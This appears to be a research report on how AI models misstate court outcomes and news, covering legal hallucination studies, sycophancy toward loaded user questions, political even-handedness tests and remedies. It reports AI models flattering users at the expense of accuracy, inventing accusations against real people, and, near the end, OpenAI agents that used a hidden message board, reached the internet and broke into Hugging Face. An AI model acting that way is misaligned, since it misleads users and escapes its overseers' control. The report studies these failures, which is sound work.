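Many legal products search a database first and pass what they find to a model, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Some vendors claimed that this method eliminated hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with about 200 questions written or chosen in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and for Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and 43% for GPT-4 without a database.

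These tools did better on questions with false premises than on any other kind. But there were only 22 such questions, and at least one was an absurd request for a case in which a pedestrian had committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. A false premise is harder to spot when it sounds plausible, such as the claim that the Supreme Court "upheld" a ruling it had only declined to review.

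Search can also return a real document that doesn't answer the question. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, it offered a real but obscure case by a different judge. In *NitiBench+*, only 48% of searches returned the legal provisions that the court had relied on. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener, a large free database of American opinions, doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a model that searches it can find a ruling without learning that a later court reversed it.

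General chatbots with web search had caught up with specialist legal products by mid-2025. LLRX reports that in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, ChatGPT answered 80% of legal research questions correctly, compared with 78–81% for specialist products and 69% for human lawyers. All these tools have changed since, but the 58% error rate of GPT-4 without search does not describe what people use now.

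Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested legal AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps before answering. Even the best performer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced at least one hallucination in 89% of its runs. The error rate per statement may be much lower. If a run contained 20 independent statements, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, 88% of runs would include an error. But an error about whether a case ended in a dismissal or a verdict can make the whole answer misleading, even if the other 19 statements are right.

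### A correct source and the wrong verb

Some of the most serious errors happen after a model has found the right document. A court opinion describes what each side argued, what the lower court decided and what earlier cases held before stating its own conclusion. To summarize the opinion in one sentence, a model must choose the right subject and verb, and the tools Magesh and Surani tested often got one of them wrong.

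Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a criminal statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. In another answer, it attributed a trial court's ruling to Alaska's supreme court, which had reversed that ruling. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case about it, but left out that the court in that case had struck the law down. Such errors are harder to catch than invented cases because the citations lead to real cases about the right subject.

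Errors like these also reach court filings. Demir cites a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by 19 October 2026. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support.

AI can help find such mistakes but still misses some. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to search for them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, found 83% of the misrepresented holdings. Across all types of error, it found 84%, but only 41% of what it flagged was a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, raised fewer false alarms, with 76% of its flags correct, but found only 63% of all the errors.

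### Rules with exceptions

A model often has to apply a rule with exceptions, such as Rule 41(b), to explain what a dismissal means. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on such rules with 225 scenarios about British immigration, insurance and an invented law on spacecraft. In some of the rules, one exception overrides another.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. People often check an answer by asking again, which here would have made them more confident in a mistake. A prompt warning the model about exceptions reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

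By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells a rule-based alternative to language models, so they have an interest in showing that models are unreliable. Their data could equally support the view that models are improving quickly. A test result applies only to the version tested, and users may have no way of knowing whether they are still using that version.

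### News answers

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest audit of AI news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

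Some of the errors resembled the o3 exam answer. Several assistants named Francis when asked who the pope was, although he had died and his successor was in office. An assistant can make the same kind of mistake about a pending lawsuit, and the user is less likely to notice.

The broadcasters asked about the news in general, so 45% is not an error rate for reports of court rulings. It also combines serious and minor faults, since an answer can be true but poorly cited. The 20% figure is more relevant to whether users were told something false, but it probably overstates the problem with current assistants because the answers were collected in May and June 2025.

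### Scientific findings and retractions

Models also tend to make scientific results sound more general than they are. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they were based on. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain an overly broad conclusion, and asking the models for accuracy made such conclusions more likely. A typical change was from past to present tense, so a treatment that "was effective" in a trial became one that "is effective". The same kind of change would turn the Swedish finding that siblings exposed to acetaminophen had no higher risk of autism into the claim that the drug cannot cause autism.

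A retraction can change the standing of a scientific article, much as a later ruling can change the standing of a court decision. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to assess 217 articles that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or the relevant problem. When the researchers asked whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

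GPT-4o-mini also guessed more often than any other model in Demir's test, so its results are a poor guide to what the best models do now. A model that can search the web may well find a retraction notice, but only if it runs a search, and a question about an article's findings does little to prompt one.

### Invented accusations about real people

Errors about outcomes can harm the people they name, and some of those people have sued. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist checked the answer, found it was false and did not publish it.

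Walters sued OpenAI for libel. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment. She held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, partly because of its warnings that it could be wrong. She also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages. The ruling decided the libel claim on its merits. Everyone agreed that ChatGPT's statement was false, so it would be a mistake to say that the court found it acceptable or true.

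The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results. The company says the summary stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses but not Wolf River, which says it lost customers because of the summary. Its case differs from Walters's because it alleges this harm, whereas the only person known to have read the false statement about Walters did not believe it. Wolf River's case was still pending in late 2025, and no court had decided whether Google was liable.

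In June 2026 MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported that a German court had held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews and that Google was challenging the ruling. On 24 July an American judge refused to end a defamation suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling allows the suit to continue but does not establish that Google defamed him.

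### The missing test

Models now do well on broad legal benchmarks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a Thomson Reuters report on its own new model, reports that ten models scored between 77% and 84% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. But most of those tasks give the model a text to analyse, so they don't show what it would tell someone who asks whether a company "got off" after a judge dismissed a case for lack of standing.

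Other papers come closer to that question but don't test it directly. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) records the procedural posture and holding of 1,000 cases, but uses them to write questions about citations. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) checks individual claims in legal briefs against the sources they cite. This could catch a wrong verb, but lawyers' briefs are very different from a chatbot's reply to a worried employee. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging, among other things, whether an authority fits a claim's procedural posture. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often describe their problems using popular misconceptions, and that a model is likely to base its answer on them.

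No published benchmark appears to test directly whether a model keeps procedural and merits outcomes apart when a layperson asks who won. The disposition and posture tasks from 2024 come closest, but neither would be enough, even with today's models. A model could pass both tasks by correctly answering that the Supreme Court "reversed" in *Murthy v. Missouri* and naming the stage the case had reached, then give the user the same false belief as the CNN headline, that the Court had approved of the government's contacts with social media companies.

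## How a user's framing changes an AI model's answer

A model with access to an accurate account of a ruling may still describe it wrongly because of how the user asked. *Framing* is the choice of words, counts and emphasis that makes an outcome appear to favour one side, and users do it as readily as the parties do. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Several studies in 2026 measured how wording produces sycophancy, but they seldom used questions about court outcomes.

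### From a loaded question to a one-sided answer

Suppose someone asks an AI model with web search, "Why was Eric Adams cleared?" The judge who dismissed the case against Adams had not cleared him. The model could still end up writing that he had, in four steps:

1. The model accepts the premise and looks for the reasons a court cleared Adams, without checking whether one did.
2. It searches in the user's words, such as "Adams cleared corruption charges".
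3. The search favours pages that contain those words. A statement from Adams's side is more likely to use "cleared" than the judge's opinion is.
4. The model summarises the statement and keeps its verb.

Every page the model cites could be real, and the answer would still be false.

Researchers have measured the first two steps fairly directly. For the third, they have tested what happens when a misleading document comes first in the results or replaces an accurate one. The only measure of the fourth is a loose one from a developer's test of political bias. No published study appears to follow a loaded question about a real ruling through all four steps.

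### How wording affects agreement

The 2024 test of false dissents and overrulings showed that models often accept an untrue premise. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, examined which wordings make this more likely. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 trivia and science questions, each with one right answer. They asked each question alone, then with a correct or an incorrect opinion from the user, phrased in 21 ways.

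Every model did worse when the user's opinion was wrong. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field came next, with a drop of 16 points. Whether users claimed or disclaimed expertise themselves changed accuracy by no more than two points. Pressure on the model, such as a request not to let the user down, had equally little effect.

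The 29-point drop probably overstates sycophancy, because a model asked what "we" think could reasonably answer X. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. The wording also differs from an employee's "we were cleared", where "we" doesn't include the model. Only 119 of the questions concerned politics and society, so the effects could be larger or smaller in disputes over rulings.

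AI models tend to agree more when a user states a claim than when the user asks a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared replies to neutral questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, with replies to statements making the corresponding claim. Replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy when the user made a statement. The scores rose further when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person.

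Not every question is safe. "Why was he cleared?" assumes that someone cleared him, and Dubois and colleagues tested only neutral yes-or-no questions. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" with a neutral version that asks what happens if you eat them. "Was he cleared?" is probably safer than "Why was he cleared?", although neither wording prompts the model to explain that nobody ruled on the accusation.

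### What happens when the model searches

Web search should help, because it can find the court's order. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether search helps when the user starts with a wrong guess. They built small fictional worlds with documents they knew supported the right answer, and gave ten models a tool for searching each world's documents. The user either asked a plain question or added a wrong answer and asked the model to check it.

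The wrong guess had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and too many responses were missing to judge Claude Fable 5. The other six models became less accurate, for different reasons. The table gives each drop in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | How often the search found contrary evidence | How often the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
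| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models ran searches that returned less contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually still found it but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Improving the search results would therefore help only some of the six models.

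The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name returned documents containing it. Commercial search engines are better at finding pages that use different words, which may weaken the effect. The documents were also only about 17 words each, and a real court opinion is much harder to misread by accident or to absorb in full.

The order of the results also mattered. In a separate experiment, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Placing the wrong one first made nine of the models choose the wrong answer more often, by between 8 and 66 points. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The ordering effect in the first case suggests a risk for the Adams question whenever a press statement ranks above the judge's opinion.

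A model may accept the claims in a misleading document without question. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. Seven models answered them with no documents, with the right documents, and with documents altered to mislead, perhaps by changing the date a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading.

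| Model | No documents | Right documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

With altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on legal questions. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, but their figures only partly support this, because four of the seven models did worse on medical questions with altered text. The difference between the two fields comes mostly from the two GPT-OSS models, which still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly.

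This experiment tested trust in documents, not in the user. Some of that trust is sensible, since a model with no other source often can't tell that someone has changed a date. A party's press statement also differs from a forged law, because it may mislead by what it leaves out without containing a false sentence.

### When the user is a party to the dispute

People involved in a dispute often have the strongest views about what happened. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tested 26 models in the role of lawyers interviewing such people. Twenty-five legal experts rewrote each of 461 court cases, 264 Chinese and 197 American, as two parallel accounts. One gives the client's beliefs in everyday language, and the other gives what the court found and why. The client's version is disputed for about two-thirds of the 5,532 paired facts.

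Another AI model plays the client and answers from the client's account. The model under test can ask questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. A panel of AI judges then compares the conversation and the memo with both accounts.

GPT-5.5 came first in legal reasoning with 0.562 out of 1, and scored 0.934 for claim support. The reasoning score averages how well the memo corrected or preserved the facts in light of the court record (0.583) and how many of the experts' legal points it addressed (0.541). The claim-support score measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims. A memo that accurately repeats a client's mistaken story can therefore score very well on support but badly on reasoning.

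In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.000 for claim support but 0.100 for resolving the facts and zero for the legal issues. It adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. An answer about a public dispute can fail in the same way if each sentence matches its cited source but that source is one party's press release.

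The simulated clients had four styles. Models performed worse with *dependent* clients, who defer to the lawyer, and *withdrawn* clients, who volunteer little, than with *cooperative* ones. Performance fell much less with *adversarial* clients, who challenge the lawyer. Missing information seems to have lowered performance more than argument did. For instance, when a withdrawn client gave evasive answers about an online report, Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with a stronger case than the client had described.

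Zhang and colleagues describe some of these failures as sycophancy, which fits the pay dispute well. But the client holds the same beliefs in all four styles, so without a neutral client for comparison, we can't tell how much of the lost score came from the client's framing. Models could also have lost points because they didn't know the law or asked too few questions. Even GPT-5.5 scored only 0.576 for asking the questions the experts considered necessary.

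The results may not carry over to someone asking a chatbot who won a case in the news. The ruling in a public dispute is often online, so the user's version adds little, whereas a client in a consultation has facts that the model needs and cannot look up. A lawyer also has a duty to look for the client's best argument, while a user asking about an outcome needs a neutral account. These differences could make public disputes easier for a model, but the many partisan pages about a famous case could make them harder.

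### What tests of even-handedness measure

AI developers have tested whether their models treat users with opposing politics the same way. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the neutral version asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The most heated conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the most heated liberal one refers to "racist border militarization".

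In OpenAI's test of political bias, GPT-5 graded models' replies from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. One of the five kinds of bias it graded was *user escalation*, language that mirrors and amplifies the user's political stance. Of the published measures, this is the closest to measuring whether a model repeats a user's loaded verb. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Emotionally charged prompts produced more, especially left-leaning ones. The test excluded web search, so it could not measure bias in the choice of sources.

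Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the first four as about equal.

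Both companies assessed their own products, with their own models as the main graders. Anthropic released its test for others to run and found that GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's even-handedness grades 92% of the time. That suggests the graders are consistent with each other, but neither company's test measures whether the replies are true.

A model that treats opposing framings alike is not necessarily accurate. Suppose that in July 2025 one user asked why the Supreme Court had upheld Trump's citizenship order, and another asked why it had struck the order down. Both premises were false, because *CASA* decided only how far injunctions could reach. A model that gave two equally detailed and confident explanations could have earned a top score for even-handedness while misinforming both users. After *Barbara* the following year, accurate answers to the same questions would have looked lopsided,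 because the model would have corrected the first user and given the second an explanation.

Anthropic's stated aims for Claude include factual accuracy, and they call for multiple perspectives only where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The even-handedness score doesn't test whether Claude can distinguish questions that have such a consensus from those that don't.

### Resisting a user who is right

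A model can also be too quick to reject what a user says, as Llama 2 was in 2024 when it denied that real cases existed. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, models sometimes answered wrongly even when the user offered the correct answer. Averaged across topics, models abandoned 4.5% of the answers they had got right on their own, even though the user agreed with them. When models had been wrong on their own, they reached the right answer only 53% of the time after the user supplied it.

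Training a model to resist users' wrong suggestions can make it more likely to reject correct ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this with 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and a simulated user tentatively suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted the correction only 27–47% of the time. Models trained with the paper's own method accepted it 65–80% of the time and still resisted wrong suggestions well. The models were older, such as LLaMA2, so current rates may be quite different.

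A model that distrusts every loaded question might wrongly correct a user whose premise is true. For example, if someone asks in late 2026 why the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's 2025 citizenship order, the model might reply that the Court has never decided the matter.

A model can also overcorrect by staying neutral when the record shows who won, for example by answering that "both sides claim victory." A test of even-handedness can miss this. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 grader sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

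But refusing to pick a side can be reasonable rather than evasive. In the experiment on result order, GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials and Opus 5 in 3%. The models had only three steps for searching and reading, and the first page of results offered one document on each side, so declining was often a fair response to what they had seen. Neutrality would also suit a question about what the International Court of Justice has decided on genocide in Gaza, but not one about who won the 2020 election.

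### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic, but this is unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses 60 everyday disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt included both sides' full accounts, and only which side was the user's and which came first varied. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both favoured the user on average. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other side instead.

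Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked models debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, with added hints for or against a "yes" answer. A plain instruction to ignore the hints helped some models but made others, including Llama 4 Scout, more responsive to them.

They had more success with ten worked examples that led the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the effect close to zero in most of the six models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist the user's suggestion, overcorrected. When the user was confident, it answered "yes" less than half as often after a hint towards "yes" as after a hint towards "no". The examples also make every prompt longer. Since the debate questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the answers became more accurate.

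In tests by Dubois and colleagues, rewriting a statement as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than a plain instruction did. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, which requires a second call. For "why was he cleared?", the rewrite would also have to remove the premise that he was cleared, perhaps by asking how the case ended and whether anyone ruled on the accusation. The researchers did not test this kind of rewrite.

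Christian and Mazor tried hiding which side the user was on. They gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with labels such as "Person D" in place of "my side", then showed its verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, which made both less biased. Some bias remained because the models tended to follow the verdict more readily when it favoured the user. The method takes extra computing and makes the user wait longer, and the models rarely used it well unless the researchers set it up for them.

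Xiao and Yu tested an instruction telling models that search to look for evidence against the leading answer. When the user had guessed wrongly, the instruction raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often under the same instruction but became 10.5 points less accurate. A different instruction, to read a source for each candidate answer, barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy. A developer therefore needs to test a remedy on the model that will use it, and to check the final answers as well as the sources the model opened.

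## How to write an accurate answer and test for it

To check a model's answers about disputes, a developer first needs to know what a good answer contains. Both a person writing an answer and a model with web search can use the procedure below.

### A procedure

1. Find the latest decision in the dispute and its date.
2. Work out who decided, what question they decided, on what record, under what standard and with what effect.
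3. Compare this with what the user's question assumes, and correct any false premise.
4. State what the decision settled and what it left open.
5. Give the wider evidence about the underlying claim separately, and name its source.

It is easy to start from a report that was accurate but is now out of date, as reports of the Maryland families' defeat were within five days. It helps to search for the parties' names with a neutral word such as "order" instead of the user's verb. The court's docket is a better source than a news story. If the search finds no ruling, the answer should give the date of the search, because a court could rule the next day.

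Readers want the result first, so the first sentence should state it, along with any correction to the question, even if this departs from the order of the research. The wider evidence needs its own sentence, or readers may think the court relied on it, but leaving it out can be just as misleading.

If a court has decided the merits, one sentence is often enough: "Yes, the Supreme Court ruled on 30 June 2026 that Trump's 2025 citizenship order was unlawful." Adding that the case reached the Court from a preliminary injunction would be accurate, but most readers would take it as a sign of doubt.

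### Replacement wording

Many misleading answers use the wrong verb. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by xAI, a rival AI company, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again. Saying that OpenAI was "cleared of theft" would wrongly suggest that the judge had weighed evidence about what those employees took.

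Some rulings partly favor each side, and an accurate sentence about such a ruling has to include both results. For example, in a proposed class action by ChatGPT users, a judge dismissed the antitrust claim against Microsoft but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

| What happened | Misleading wording | Better wording |
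|---|---|---|
| The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal | "upheld the ruling" | "declined to hear the case" |
| A judge dismissed a suit for lack of standing | "cleared the company" | "dismissed the suit without deciding whether the accusation was true" |
| A judge dismissed a late suit | "threw it out on a technicality" | "dismissed the suit because it came a year after the deadline" |
| A judge dismissed xAI's suit | "found that OpenAI stole nothing" | "ruled that xAI had not alleged enough facts to support its claim" |
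| A judge refused to dismiss a suit | "backed the accusers" | "allowed the suit to continue" |
| A judge issued a preliminary injunction | "struck down the policy" | "blocked the policy for now, finding it probably unlawful" |
| A company settled | "admitted it" | "settled without admitting fault, and no court ruled on the claim" |
| A jury acquitted someone | "proved her innocent" | "found her not guilty" |
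| An agency closed a file | "found no discrimination" | "closed the file without deciding whether there was discrimination" |
| A state sued a company | "found that the company broke the law" | "sued the company, alleging that it broke the law" |

The better wording should be used only when it fits the facts. For example, "declined to hear" would be wrong for a one-line affirmance. Cautious wording can also mislead, as in "OpenAI's models allegedly broke into Hugging Face", because OpenAI itself confirmed the break-in in July 2026.

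### "Was OpenAI found responsible for the Hugging Face break-in?"

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had done it. Someone who asks whether OpenAI "was found responsible" could be asking whether its models did it, whether the company was careless or whether it broke the law. The available documents cover these questions to very different degrees.

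OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in on 21 July to several of its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that one of the company's teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders handling a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Companies rarely volunteer such facts unless they are true, so OpenAI's statements are good evidence of what happened, but they are not an admission that it broke the law.

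METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, partly with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. The investigation therefore did not determine whether OpenAI had been careless.

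California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up related profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents its facts as allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes but may not know first-hand.

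That qualification tends to disappear outside the complaint. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta writing in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", without "allegedly". The California Attorney General's press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) uses "alleging" in its first sentence, but the line above that sentence refers to "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". A model that summarised only that line would present an accusation as fact.

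Officials can also get details wrong, or describe them in a way the other side disputes. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its August post, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI describes the main model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release.

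No court had ruled on California's claims by 5 December 2026. A critic of OpenAI might still write:

> Yes. California found that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public, and independent investigators confirmed it. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI more than 80 times.

California alleged this but made no finding, and the investigators did not examine whether OpenAI had endangered the public. The figure of 80 comes from the complaint, in which California writes that OpenAI admitted it to the Attorney General's office. An AI system should attribute the figure to California unless OpenAI confirms it.

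A supporter of OpenAI might write:

> No. Independent investigators looked into the incident and did not blame OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive said there was no malicious intent, and no court has held the company responsible.

This is harder to catch because every statement in it is true. But the investigators had not set out to decide who was to blame, a company can be careless without malice, and California had sued less than three weeks earlier. The answer also leaves out that OpenAI's models did it. A good short answer would be:

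> No court has ruled on that as of 5 December 2026. OpenAI says its AI models broke into Hugging Face in July during a test. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it lacked adequate safeguards and ignored or missed warning signs, and the case is undecided.

If the user asked why OpenAI was found liable, or why it was cleared, the answer should begin "It wasn't" and then give the same facts. A longer version could add that OpenAI's own account supports part of California's case, because it has acknowledged that its controls failed and that it missed early signs. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke California law.

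### Checking a claim against its source

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a more formal check in *Position*. They argue that a legal claim needs *warrant*, which they write as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, court, date and procedural posture. A claim has warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current and has the legal status that the model gives it. They apply the test to consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does or how the user assesses a legal risk.

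In the main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model could say yes and cite a real rule on appeal deadlines that gives 30 days, but the answer would be wrong because another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

The same test works on the OpenAI question. Let c be "OpenAI broke California law", let a be the state's complaint, and let k be a California court in December 2026 that has not yet ruled. The complaint exists and is relevant, but W fails because a complaint is only an accusation. If c becomes "California alleges that OpenAI broke state law", the same complaint is enough. A later ruling would change k and might change the answer.

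Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways an answer can fail. The examples in the table apply them to disputes covered above.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | Citing a judgment against OpenAI over the break-in, when there is none |
| Attribution | Citing METR's investigation as proof that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate |
| Authority status | Presenting a dissent or a complaint as a ruling |
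| Jurisdiction | Telling an American user that Google is liable for false AI summaries because a German court said so |
| Temporality | Saying in late 2026 that the Supreme Court has not ruled on the 2025 citizenship order |
| Procedural posture | Treating a refusal to dismiss Starbuck's suit as a finding that Google defamed him |
| False-premise compliance | Explaining why a court "cleared" Eric Adams |
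| Epistemic overreach | Stating confidently that California will win |

They also separate the accuracy of a claim from the choice of response. A model can *answer*, *narrow*, *ask*, *warn*, *correct* or *abstain*, or combine these. Suppose a worker writes, "The EEOC cleared my employer, so can I still sue?" The model should correct the premise if the agency only closed its file, and ask for the date of the notice. It can answer that the worker can usually sue, narrow that answer to the type of notice the worker received, and warn that the deadline is often 90 days. It should abstain only from claims it can't support, such as whether the worker would win.

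To show how the scoring works, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six prompts by hand. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of claims and authorities. Because the researchers designed the answers to differ and tested no deployed model, the results show that someone can apply the labels but don't measure how often real models fail. Every blanket refusal failed on the choice of response because a useful, well-supported answer was possible. A plain "yes, 30 days" passed when both parties to the appeal were private, so the framework doesn't reward caution for its own sake.

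They also propose weighting each error by the harm it could cause. The score is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all consequential claims. Suppose an answer makes three minor claims, each with a weight of 1, and states a filing deadline with a weight of 5. If only the deadline is wrong, the ordinary error rate is 25%, but the weighted rate is 5/8, or about 63%. A wrong verb in an answer about who won might deserve a similarly high weight.

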